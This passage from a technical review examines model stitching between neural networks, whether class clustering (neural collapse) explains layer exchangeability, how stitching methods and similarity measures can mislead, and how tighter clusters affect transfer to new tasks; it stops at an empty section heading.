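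An exchange can therefore work despite a lot of spread, as long as little of it lies in the directions that distinguish the classes. We would expect this if the NC1 ratio, which counts only spread in those directions, is a better guide than V. If clustering is to explain these results, "clustering" has to mean something closer to a wide linear margin than to compact groups of points.

### Recovering the image from a stitched network

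Balogh and Jelasity looked for a different kind of evidence by reconstructing images from stitched networks. They gave a network F an image x and recorded its representation after the eighth and last block. They then searched for an image whose representation was as close as possible to the recorded one:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\lVert F_{\le 8}(x')-F_{\le 8}(x)\rVert_2$$

This search, called inversion, finds an image that looks like the original in a robust network but not in a standard one, even though the representations of the found image and the original nearly match in both. The experiment tested inversion on a network that combines the first six blocks of the robust network R1 with the last two blocks of the standard network N1.

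The reconstructions still resembled the originals, perhaps more than those from the complete robust network. They also stayed recognisable when the last two blocks came from the SVHN network, which had not been trained on such pictures, and when the researchers fitted the stitching layer on ordinary instead of attacked images. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the last layers have less to do with robustness than with the general task of sorting inputs into classes. Their evidence is a small set of reconstructed pictures that they judged by eye.

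The last layers of a standard network can evidently replace those of a robust one without destroying what makes the robust network invertible, which supports the view that the two kinds of network differ mainly in their earlier layers. But inversion would be impossible if the representations had fully collapsed. If every picture of a cat had the same representation, the search could return any cat. It returned the particular cat, so the last layers preserved much more information than the class label.

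However, tight clusters can still allow good reconstructions. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is 0 for cats and 10 for dogs, and the second is the picture's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by 100. If brightness varies evenly over that scale, V is less than one ten-millionth. The search can still recover the brightness exactly, because only the correct value brings the distance to zero. Clusters are tight when such detail makes up little of the total distance, but inversion only needs the detail to survive. A successful inversion therefore rules out perfect collapse but not very tight clusters.

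It also doesn't show whether the detail helps with the exchange. The end model could be using some of it to tell difficult pictures apart, or passing it along without any effect on the answer.

### Networks with later layers fixed in advance

If late layers only rearrange clusters, researchers should be able to choose those layers' weights before training. Rangamani and colleagues fixed the last four layers of a ten-layer network to simplex matrices without losing accuracy. Liu later did the same in a five-layer fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST (*Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, 2024).

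| Layers fixed | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.02% | 89.58% |
| Last one | 98.13% | 89.44% |
| Last two | 97.59% | 89.20% |
| Last three | 96.87% | 88.50% |

Fixing the last layer barely reduced accuracy, while fixing three layers reduced it by about one percentage point. Liu attributes the difference to depth. In the unconstrained network, classifying inputs by the nearest class mean did not become reliable until the fourth layer, so only the fifth could be fixed safely. A method that fixed each layer once its nearest-mean error fell below 10% reached a final test accuracy of 89.38%.

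Liu also fixed the fully connected layers of a small vision transformer. This removed two thirds of the trainable weights and left test accuracy at 89.78%, compared with 89.80% before. The case for clustering is weaker here, because these layers had not shown the same collapse and the attention layers around them could still learn. For both architectures, Liu reports the best accuracy reached and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

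Giving two networks the same fixed last layers makes those layers exchangeable because they are identical. This cannot explain why layers that two networks learned separately are exchangeable.

Sharing a simplex may not make the whole representation compatible either. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues studied image search systems that update their network but keep the representations stored by older versions, in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (2026). They fixed the classifier to one simplex so that every version would put a given class in the same direction. They proved that this makes the versions compatible on average if each update tightens the classes.

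In practice, matching the class directions did not by itself make the representations interchangeable, so they needed an additional training loss that ties each image's new representation to its old one. They trained networks on CIFAR100 in seven rounds and tested them on the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR10. In 86% of the pairs, the newer network could search the older network's stored images better than the older network itself could. An earlier method with the same fixed simplex but a different additional loss managed this in 38%. Image search is a harder test than stitching because it uses no fitted map and involves classes the network has never learned.

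### Is clustering necessary?

Layer exchange does not always require clustering. Standard and robust networks can exchange their early layers without losing plain accuracy, even though early layers do not have tight class clusters. In the image classifiers that Parker and colleagues measured, the spread within classes fell roughly linearly with depth through the earlier layers and levelled off only in the deeper ones. In their CIFAR100 networks, this spread did not fall significantly during training.

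The failures at early cuts are also hard to interpret, because a poorly fitted stitching layer can contribute to them. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large image networks trained on different image collections, and tested them on a dataset neither had been trained to classify. With DINOv2 as the front model and the stitching layer trained on the task loss, accuracy was 25.1% after the second of 24 layers and 68.6% after the twenty-second. When they first trained the stitching layer to reproduce SigLIP2's final representation, accuracy after the second layer rose to 51.7%. The clusters at that layer had not changed, so the gain of 26.6 percentage points came from fitting the stitching layer better.

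Their stitching layer was a small nonlinear network, so it could correct for more complex differences between the two networks than an affine map could. But the late exchanges also show that the networks don't need to be trained on the same labels, since neither had learned the classes in the test. Any class structure in their representations must have come from more general training.

An autoencoder compresses an image with an encoder and rebuilds it with a decoder, and needs no labels. Smith and colleagues stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothes to a decoder trained on handwritten digits. In one version, they paired each kind of clothing with a digit. In another, they ignored the labels and matched individual representations to minimize the total distance between pairs. Both versions produced images that looked like digits, and the version without labels produced clearer ones.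 An encoder trained on CIFAR10 gave similar results. This is a much looser test than classification, since any image that looks like a digit counts as a success.

### Is clustering the actual cause?

Clustering is a good candidate explanation for layer transfer between real classifiers at late cuts, but there are several others. Classes become more clustered towards the output, but they also become easier to separate linearly. The stitching layer also has more channels and fewer positions to match, and the end model has fewer layers left in which an error can grow. Any of these changes could make late layers easier to exchange.

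The random clusters help separate these factors because they stay equally tight as the cut moves. Accuracy on the ImageNet network still rose from about 4% to 100%, so depth must matter for reasons other than clustering, at least with 1,000 classes. When the same experiment held the depth fixed and increased the noise, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points. We would expect the opposite pattern if clustering alone made the difference between early and late layers.

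The hypothesis came from the observation that a robust front model keeps its robustness when a standard network supplies the last layers. Artificial clusters also cannot test this observation, because they are made of random numbers and have no input image for an attacker to change. Smith and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy in their other experiments, and Balogh and Jelasity report only plain accuracy for the exchanges between CIFAR10 and SVHN.

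A direct test would vary clustering in real networks, keep their accuracy the same and measure how well they exchange layers. No published study appears to have done this, but several come close:

- Han and colleagues kept V high during training without losing test accuracy, but they did not stitch the resulting networks.
- Truong and Phan exchanged classifiers between five networks, but all five had collapsed below the same threshold.
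- Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, compared networks that were equally good at a small retrieval task. They could exchange representations without a fitted map if they had trained towards a shared target, but equal ability alone was not enough. The comparison varied the training target, not the clustering.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. One could train several CIFAR10 networks to the same accuracy with different amounts of clustering, and use each as the front model for the same end model. The networks would have to differ in the NC1 ratio as well as in V, and they would have to be cut a few layers before the classifier, where stitching is more than a linear probe. If the less clustered networks worked just as well as front models, linear separability would be the better explanation.

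## Does a successful exchange show that two networks represent the same things?

A successful exchange shows that the last layers of one network can use the output of another network's first layers. But a trained classifier can also use clusters of random noise, so good accuracy alone cannot support the stronger conclusion, drawn by many researchers, that the two networks hold similar information about their inputs. Since 2022, several groups have investigated why this inference fails and proposed stricter tests.

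### The case for the inference

Bansal and colleagues described two extreme scenarios. In "snowflakes", every training run produces a network with incompatible internal representations. In "Anna Karenina", named after the novel's opening line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The team argued that stitching would fail for snowflakes because a simple map could not connect two very different representations. Their stitched networks lost only a few points of accuracy at any cut, so they concluded that well-trained networks have essentially equivalent representations.

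They also considered stitching a better test than CKA, which gives weight to every coordinate of a representation, including those that later layers ignore. Suppose a representation has 10 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and we append 1,000 coordinates of random noise with the same variance. The CKA between the original and the extended version is only 0.10, although the useful part hasn't changed. A stitching layer can drop the noise. The results also differed for a real pair of CIFAR10 networks, one trained with labels and the other largely without. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while stitching never lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points.

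If representations form tight class clusters, an affine map can make them compatible with a different network, whatever information the front model used to form the clusters. Inferring shared representations from a successful exchange is weak because it assumes that an affine map can't do this. The control with an untrained front model doesn't detect the problem, because only a trained front model has learned to separate the classes, perhaps in a different way from the end model.

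### Late layers fit much earlier ones

Problems with using stitching accuracy to measure similarity first appeared when researchers joined layers at different depths. In *Model Stitching*, Adriano Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR10, each with 10 to 18 layers. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, they joined every block of the front model to every block of the end model. If stitching accuracy measures similarity, each layer should fit best with its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

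Each layer of the front model worked when joined to almost every layer at the same relative depth or earlier in the end model. The output of a late block could enter another network near its beginning, pass through most of that network's blocks, and still give an accuracy of around 90%. Joining an early layer of the front model to a much later layer of the end model did not work.

Hernandez and colleagues considered several explanations. Neural networks might keep far more detail than researchers had assumed, or the stitching layer might need to pass on only the class. The stitching layer might also be "hacking" the end model by producing unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer, much as an adversarial example triggers a wrong one. The last two explanations are compatible, since the stitching layer can pass on the class in a form the end model has never received.

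The test for hacking involved training a second set of stitching layers to reproduce the end model's own representation. The ordinary stitching layers' outputs were usually further from that representation than the second set's, but the gap was too small and irregular to show whether hacking had occurred. The second set gave poor accuracy, even after 30 passes through the data instead of 4.

### Representations the end model never normally produces

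Balogh and Jelasity found much stronger evidence for hacking in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR10, varying only the random initialisation. They started each stitching layer from the direct matching solution for 100 images, then trained it on the task loss for 30 passes. They built a separate detector for each layer to check whether the stitching layer's output still resembled the end model's normal activations.

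Each detector is a classifier that takes the end model's activations at one layer as input and learns to predict the label of the image behind them. Its class scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ give an energy

$$E=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

which is low when at least one score is high. Scores of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of −10.0, while scores of 1, 0 and 0 give −1.55. In a second round of training, the detector also receives activations produced by a large collection of unrelated images, and learns to give them higher energies than the normal ones.

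Balogh and Jelasity then passed stitched activations to the detector and computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. At 0.5 the detector cannot distinguish the two kinds of activation, and at 1 it separates them completely.

After task loss matching, the AUROC was close to 1 for most pairs of layers, even though most of the stitched networks were very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers joined to themselves produced abnormal activations even though the stitching layer had started as the identity map. Direct matching produced abnormal activations only when the stitched network's accuracy was low.

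Clustering helps explain why task loss matching drifts so far. When each class forms a tight cluster, many maps give the right labels, and extreme maps can have a lower training loss, like the one that sent two classes to −500 and 500 in the earlier example.

Abnormal activations also make task loss matching unreliable for comparing layers. For each layer, Balogh and Jelasity found the most similar layer and counted how often it was the same layer of the same network, or the corresponding layer of another network. Direct matching provides two scores for this test, the stitched network's accuracy and the remaining distance between the matched representations.

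| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching (accuracy) | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching (distance) | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.33% | 12.5% | 8.33% |

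Direct matching is easy within one network, because the identity map reproduces a layer exactly. Even so, task loss matching identified only 51 of the 80 ResNet blocks and 29 of the 120 transformer blocks. Some of these failures may be a ceiling effect, since tiny differences decide the match when many layers give almost full accuracy. But we can't use a measure to find which layers correspond if it rates most of them as almost equally similar.

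Between two ResNets, the distance left after direct matching identified layers almost as well as CKA did. No measure did well on transformers, perhaps because their representations change less from block to block.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether similarity scores track what a linear probe can extract from a representation. They compared different layers across training runs, and full representations with versions from which they had removed more and more directions. Over three datasets and two architectures, the rank correlation with probe accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98 for direct matching accuracy, but fell as low as 0.63 for CKA.

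### What direct matching can miss

Direct matching has the opposite weakness, because it fits the end model's representation without regard to how later layers use it. Suppose the end model represents cats facing left as −10, cats facing right as 10, and dogs as 0, and its next layer takes the absolute value. The front model puts all cats at one point and all dogs at another. The least-squares solution sends cats to the average of −10 and 10, which is 0, so the stitched network gives cats and dogs the same output. Sending all cats to 10 would give perfect accuracy.

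Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, proposed a compromise. Their method also compares the stitched network with the end model at later layers. Let $F_l(x)$ be the stitched network's representation at layer l of the end model, and let p be the penultimate layer. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{l=j}^{p} C_l\,\frac{\lVert F_l(x)-g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}{\lVert g_{\le l}(x)\rVert}$$

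with weights $C_l$ that add up to 1 and are equal by default. The term for l = j is direct matching, apart from the scaling. The others require the end model's later layers to respond to the mapped representation as they would to their normal input. The sum stops before the class scores so that the stitching layer cannot exploit quirks of the final decision boundaries. In the example with cats, the average distance at the cut is the same for every point between −10 and 10, and the next layer's term then favours −10 or 10 over 0.

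To test functional latent alignment, researchers fitted stitching layers on images from only some of the CIFAR10 classes and measured accuracy on all ten. When the front model had trained on a different dataset, functional latent alignment kept the most accuracy, while methods that fit the stitching layer to labels or to the end model's outputs overfitted more. A stitching layer that still works on classes left out of the fitting must match more than the positions of the classes used to fit it.

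Their results also complicate the explanation for late layers fitting early ones. Functional latent alignment uses no labels, but it too could join late layers to much earlier ones and not the reverse. This asymmetry grew as they included more of the later layers in the objective. They concluded that the pattern reflects how the networks work and isn't just an artefact of training on the task loss. When they averaged the scores for both directions, each layer of a network was again most similar to itself.

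They also argued that Balogh and Jelasity had put direct matching at a disadvantage by fitting it on only 100 images and not updating the normalisation statistics. Direct matching became more accurate with the full training set and updated statistics.

### Inputs the front model cannot tell apart

Direct matching keeps activations normal, but it doesn't ensure that two networks rely on the same information. When the networks were cut at late layers, it still matched the network that relied on added pixels to an ordinary CIFAR10 network, because the images used for fitting contained the cues that each network used.

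In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the later version of their work, Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images used for fitting. They wanted to know whether the end model ignores the same differences between inputs as the front model does. Their procedure has three steps:

- For each training image x, start from an image x′ of random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps, until the front model's representation of x′ at the cut nearly equals its representation of x.
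- Feed each x′ to both networks, and fit the stitching layer so that the stitched network reproduces the end model's response to x′.
- Run the stitched network and the end model on ordinary test images, and measure how well their predictions agree.

The earlier pair of networks, which represent an image as 100v and as u, illustrates the effect, with the first as the front model. On ordinary images the two representations are equal, so the identity map is a perfect stitching layer.

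Now suppose an image of class A has u = −1 and v = −0.01, and the search starts at u = 0.4 and v = 0.3. The search changes v to −0.01 but leaves u at 0.4, because u has no effect on the front model. The end model then represents the new image as 0.4. For another image of the same class, the search might leave u at −0.7. The targets are therefore unrelated to anything the front model represents, so the best affine map sends every image to the average target. The stitched network gives the same answer for every ordinary image and is right for only half of them.

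If both networks used v, both would treat the counterpart image as class A, and the fit would succeed. The test therefore requires the end model to be able to use the front model's representation, and to treat two inputs as the same whenever the front model does.

The objectives of direct matching, functional latent alignment and imitation of the end model's outputs all use the end model's response to x′. Fitting to true labels doesn't, because the label of x′ stays "cat" however the end model responds to it. Stitching layers fitted to labels gave much the same results as ordinary stitching.

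To measure agreement, Athanasiadis and colleagues compared the class probabilities of the end model, g(x), with those of the stitched network, F(x):

$$\frac{g(x)^\top F(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^\top g(x),\;F(x)^\top F(x)\big)}$$

The score is 1 if the end model and the stitched network give identical probabilities, and 0.1 if the end model is certain of one class and the stitched network gives ten classes equal probability. For a network that relied on added pixels and one that relied on objects, agreement fell to chance level, although the two had scored as highly similar under ordinary stitching at late cuts.

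A related error arose when Athanasiadis and colleagues marked the fitting images with pixels that revealed the class, a cue neither network had learned to use. Ordinary stitching layers came to rely on these pixels, so part of the apparent compatibility came from the added cue. Direct matching and functional latent alignment largely avoided this error on the same images.

Agreement under the new test mostly declined with depth, while late layers are usually easy to exchange in ordinary stitching. Clustering could account for both results. A layer that maps thousands of different cat pictures close to one point discards most of what distinguishes them, and many other images could map to the same point. An affine map can easily move such a cluster, but the end model has to treat all those images alike to pass the new test. Two networks may discard different information, and they have more chances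 to differ when their layers discard more.

The stricter test also has limits. The search starts from noise, and for a standard network the resulting image generally doesn't resemble the original. Two networks may respond differently to such images and still use the same features in photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that functional similarity has no ground truth, so they have to judge a method by cases where the answer seems clear.

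One of these checks was to stitch a network to itself, where the identity map would be a perfect solution. The stitching layer still failed to find a good map when it was trained to imitate the outputs of ViT-Base, a larger vision transformer, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers counted this as a failure of the fitting method.

### Robust and standard networks compared again

The 2023 experiments had suggested that robust and standard networks are similar when judged by accuracy on ordinary images, since every pairing kept that accuracy wherever the networks were joined. Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduced this result with functional latent alignment when they fitted the stitching layer on ordinary images. Their robust ResNet-18s correctly labelled about 85% of ordinary CIFAR10 images and 41% of attacked ones.

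Fitting the stitching layers on attacked images gave different results depending on the method. When both networks were standard, stitching layers trained on labels or on the end model's outputs gained some robust accuracy but lost plain accuracy. Neither network was robust, so this gain cannot be a measure of something they share. With direct matching and functional latent alignment, the stitched network's behaviour changed smoothly from one network's to the other's in most pairings. The exception was a standard front model with a robust end model, where accuracy fell to chance at the penultimate layer under both methods.

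When the comparison used images that the front model cannot tell apart, robust and standard networks agreed less than ordinary stitching had suggested. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other pairing, a difference that ordinary stitching had not shown. The pattern held for ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR10, and for two architectures on the 100-class subset of ImageNet.

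This agrees with the studies that found higher CKA between robust networks on inverted images. But both methods use similar images, so they could share a bias. Robust networks may agree so strongly in part because their inverted images look natural, and another robust network is likely to recognise an image that resembles the original.

This evidence weakens the claim that standard and robust networks have similar representations, but it doesn't overturn the 2023 finding that a standard network's last layers can replace those of a robust network. Those layers can evidently work with a representation that responds to different changes in the image than their own network's does.

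### A good map in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, used information theory to work out what a stitching score measures. Ordinary mutual information includes everything a representation reveals about the label, however hard it is to extract, while usable information includes only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. For example, if the family consists of linear classifiers, a representation contains little usable information when only a deep network could separate the classes.

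For stitching, the relevant predictors are the end model's last layers, used either directly or after one of the allowed maps. Let CE(·) be the average cross-entropy loss. The usable information about the label that the end model's representation has and the front model's lacks is then

$$\max\Big(0,\;\min_{T}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}\big)-\mathrm{CE}(g)\Big)$$

This is the stitching penalty, measured as a loss and never allowed to be negative. If it is zero, the front model supplies everything about the label that these last layers could get from the end model's own representation. The front model may supply more, so a zero penalty in one direction doesn't show that the two representations are equivalent. To show that, we also need a good map from the end model's representation into the front model's last layers.

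Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the stitched network's accuracy by the end model's accuracy in each direction and use the lower ratio as the score. If a late layer fits an early one with a ratio of 0.98 but the reverse gives only 0.40, the pair scores 0.40. This gives low scores to one-way matches like those Hernandez and colleagues found.

Their explanation for the asymmetry fits those matches less well. They point out that a layer's input can always be mapped to its output, because the layer itself is such a map, while the reverse may fail if the layer has discarded information. This argument assumes that the map can be as complex as the layer. With affine maps, Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. A late representation fits an early layer because it still contains the class, while an early representation doesn't fit a late layer because an affine map cannot replace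 the missing nonlinear layers.

Similarity also depends on the task. If two representations support the same distinctions among fine classes, they also support the same distinctions among broader groups of those classes. The reverse doesn't hold, since two networks can both separate animals from vehicles while only one separates cats from dogs. Almudévar and Ortega treat reconstructing the whole input as the finest possible task, and define representational similarity as success on that task. If the permitted maps are rich enough, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task that depends only on the input.

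They tested these claims on 58 networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, comparing only networks of the same type, convolutional or fully connected. Many pairs stitched well in one direction but badly in the other. On CIFAR100, similarity for the 20 broad groups was at least as high as for the 100 classes, with rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in the fitting. They also measured how much of the variance in each representation a linear map from the other could explain. When this share approached 100% in both directions, stitching almost always worked, but it also often worked when the share was low.

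A two-way test still wouldn't detect that two networks rely on different cues. Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks could be stitched in both directions when each digit had its own background colour. In Almudévar and Ortega's terms, this result is correct, because colour and shape carry the same information about the label on those images. The networks would differ only on a task, or on images, where colour and shape carry different information about the label.

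### The dispute over convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They cite successful stitching as supporting evidence, including Lenc and Vedaldi's exchange between a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of scenes. Their own measurements use a different method, counting how many of an example's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

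Smith and colleagues reject stitching as evidence for this hypothesis. They had stitched an ImageNet network to a network for bird song, and clusters of random noise to an ImageNet network. It is hard to see what model of reality all three could share. They find it more plausible that the representations were compatible largely because they were well clustered. They leave open whether networks are converging, and ask for evidence beyond functional tests.

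The objection applies mainly to late cuts, but success at an early cut isn't strong evidence of convergence either. Hernandez and colleagues found that even untrained networks could sometimes supply the first layers, probably because those few layers changed the image so little that the stitching layer could undo the changes.

The nearest-neighbour evidence doesn't depend on stitching. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that correcting for network size removes most of the apparent convergence in CKA-type scores, but agreement between nearest neighbours remains.

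### What stitching can still establish

Stitching remains a direct test of whether parts of one network can be reused in another. Bansal and colleagues point out that its result has a clear unit. A penalty of three percentage points means that replacing the first layers lowers accuracy by three points, whereas the difference between CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9 has no such direct interpretation. Someone who wants to combine existing networks may not care whether the end model receives abnormal activations, as long as the combination performs well on the inputs it will process.

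Hernandez and colleagues defended functional tests despite their own surprising results. They argued that researchers understand tasks much better than the geometry of representations, so it makes sense to define similarity by what a representation can do. On this view, the surprising results are a reason to develop better tasks and better controls, such as the added-pixel experiments.

Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed exchange under task loss matching as evidence that two representations are not functionally similar. This method can rely on abnormal activations and any cue in the fitting images, so a pair that fails even then is unlikely to be compatible under a stricter method.

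A failed exchange is evidence of incompatibility only if the fitting worked and the front model is good enough at the task. Poor fitting held back the stitched foundation models at an early cut, and the network trained on stylized pictures was a weak front model. Stitching a network to itself with the same settings helps identify a fitting problem, because a perfect map is known to exist. A linear probe on the front model can show whether its classes are separable at the cut. If both checks succeed and the exchange still fails, incompatibility is a much more likely explanation.

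## Does tighter clustering help or harm transfer to new tasks?

Tight clusters help with a new task when they form around that task's own classes. They often do harm when they form only around the classes the network originally learned, because the network may have lost differences between inputs that matter for the new task. Unlike stitching, this kind of transfer involves training a new classifier on top of the frozen layers. Some practitioners also fine-tune, or continue training, some or all of the old layers.

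### Why clusters might carry over to new classes

Galanti and colleagues proposed that neural collapse is why pretrained classifiers can learn new classes from a few labelled examples. They first considered the source classes, which are the classes the network was trained on. If V is small on the training images, it should also be small on new images of the same classes. Any excess over the training value should shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training images per class.

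They then applied the same reasoning to the classes themselves. Suppose the source classes and the new classes are independent draws from a single distribution over classes. The s source classes are then a sample that indicates how well the network clusters classes in general. For two new classes P and P′, the bound has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(P,P')\big]\;\le\;\operatorname{Avg}_{i\neq j}V(P_i,P_j)\;+\;\frac{C}{\sqrt{s}}$$

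where $P_1,\dots,P_s$ are the source classes, and we ignore a logarithmic factor. In words, new classes cluster almost as tightly as the source classes on average, provided there are many source classes. The factor C grows with the number of dimensions and with the largest spread within a class. It also grows as the smallest distance between any two class means shrinks, and that includes the means of classes the network has never seen.

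A small V then limits the error of a simple classifier that averages n labelled examples of each new class and picks the nearest average. With k new classes, its expected error is at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\,(1+1/n)$$

This bound is loose. With five classes, five examples of each and V = 0.01, it allows an error of 77%, while random guessing gives 80%. If the clusters are spherical, the 1 in the brackets becomes 1/p, where p is the number of dimensions. With 256 dimensions, the bound falls to 13%.

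The condition on distances between means is the main weakness. A network that maps terriers and spaniels to the same point violates it, and the bound then guarantees nothing about telling them apart. The assumption that all classes come from a single distribution can also fail. It is reasonable for a random split of one dataset's classes, but less so when a network trained on everyday objects has to distinguish car models.

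Galanti and colleagues used the favourable kind of split in their experiments. They trained convolutional networks on 5 to 60 classes from four datasets, then tested them on five-way tasks with other classes from the same dataset. On Mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, one network reached 58.1% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 72.0% with five.

As the number of source classes rose, the new classes formed tighter clusters and accuracy on them improved. But the source classes formed looser clusters, because a task with more classes is harder to learn. The networks that transferred best therefore did not have the tightest source clusters. More source classes also bring more varied images, so better features could have caused both the tighter new clusters and the higher accuracy.

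### Losses that tighten the clusters

To find out what tightness itself does, we need networks that have learned the same classes but cluster them differently. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine different losses and regularisers, eight networks for each. They measured class separation in the penultimate layer as

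$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where the distance between two representations is one minus their cosine, $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. A value near 1 means tight clusters. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations for eight other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the losses and three of the datasets.

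| Training loss | Class separation | ImageNet | CIFAR100 | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Every alternative loss separated the ImageNet classes more than plain cross-entropy did. Across the nine losses, those with greater class separation tended to have lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

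Different losses could also change the features in ways other than clustering, so Kornblith and colleagues varied only the temperature within one loss, cosine softmax. This loss scores each class by the cosine between the representation and the class's weight vector, divided by the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy at recognizing car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is the best evidence that tighter clustering harms transfer, because ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

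The pet dataset is an exception, as slightly tighter clusters helped there, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Networks with tighter clusters also did better when Kornblith and colleagues trained a new classifier for the original thousand classes on 40,000 held-out images. They describe the tighter representations as overfitted to the training classes, not to the training images.

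The harm is mostly in the last layers. Measured by CKA, the representations differed greatly between losses only in about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers a lot. After full fine-tuning, average accuracy across the eight datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses.

### How squeezing a cluster loses information

A network can keep its accuracy on the old task while becoming useless for a new one. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs, and the new task is to tell long-haired animals from short-haired ones. The network represents each animal with two numbers. The first is 0 for cats and 10 for dogs. The second is c for long hair and −c for short hair, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half the animals of each species have long hair.

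With c = 1, V for cats and dogs is 0.01, and a linear classifier does both tasks almost perfectly. With c = 0.05, V falls to 0.0001, so the clusters are about 80 times tighter by this measure. The network still separates cats from dogs, but no classifier using this representation can label more than 69% of the animals correctly by hair length, and with c = 0 none can do better than chance.

The damage comes from shrinking the hair signal while the noise stays the same. If training shrank both by the same factor, V would fall just as far but the detail would stay recoverable, as it did in the merged CIFAR10 classes. Low spread on the source classes therefore makes a loss of useful detail more likely, but doesn't prove it.

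### Measuring clusters on the new classes

Measuring clustering on the new task's own labels is safer. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) report in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* that Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that collapse measures on the target data correlated with how well different pretrained models transferred. This can help someone choose a model without training a classifier on each. But it is a less satisfying explanation of transfer, because saying that a model clusters the new classes is close to saying that they are easy to classify.

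Even on the right labels, V can be misleading. In the example with c = 1, long-haired animals include both cats and dogs, so the species difference counts as spread within the class. V for the hair task is 6.25, which looks hopeless, although a linear classifier makes almost no mistakes. Luthra and colleagues therefore count only spread along the line that joins two class means:

$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_i\,u}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2}$$

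Here $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of class i, and u is the unit vector from one class mean to the other. For the hair task, this directional measure is 0.0025 when c = 1 and 1 when c = 0.05.

The link to accuracy is short. If the class means are known exactly, an example of class i gets the wrong label only if it lies more than half the distance to the other mean along u. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its average by a given amount, then gives

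$$\Pr(\text{error})\;\le\;\frac{4\tilde V_{ij}}{1+4\tilde V_{ij}}$$

This is at most 1% for the hair task with c = 1. With few labelled examples, total spread still matters, because the classifier has to estimate the means. If four of five long-haired examples happen to be dogs, the estimated mean shifts towards the dogs. The full bounds include extra terms for this estimation error, which shrink as the number of examples grows.

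Luthra and colleagues tested the measure on self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels and include many current general-purpose encoders. Across several kinds of self-supervised training, the directional measure fell sharply while V stayed large, and the bounds closely tracked the error of few-shot classifiers. They also proved that if a representation has a small directional measure for two independent, balanced labellings, the line separating the classes in one labelling must be nearly perpendicular to the line for the other, as with species and hair length in the example. One representation can then serve many tasks, because each task's distinctions lie in directions that don't affect the others.

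The two findings are easier to reconcile because they concern different classes. The bound of Galanti and colleagues requires tight clusters of the new classes, while the losses that Kornblith and colleagues studied tightened clusters of the original training classes. Self-supervised training uses no class labels to pull all dog images together, so it is less likely to discard the features that distinguish one dog from another.

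### Loosening the clusters on purpose

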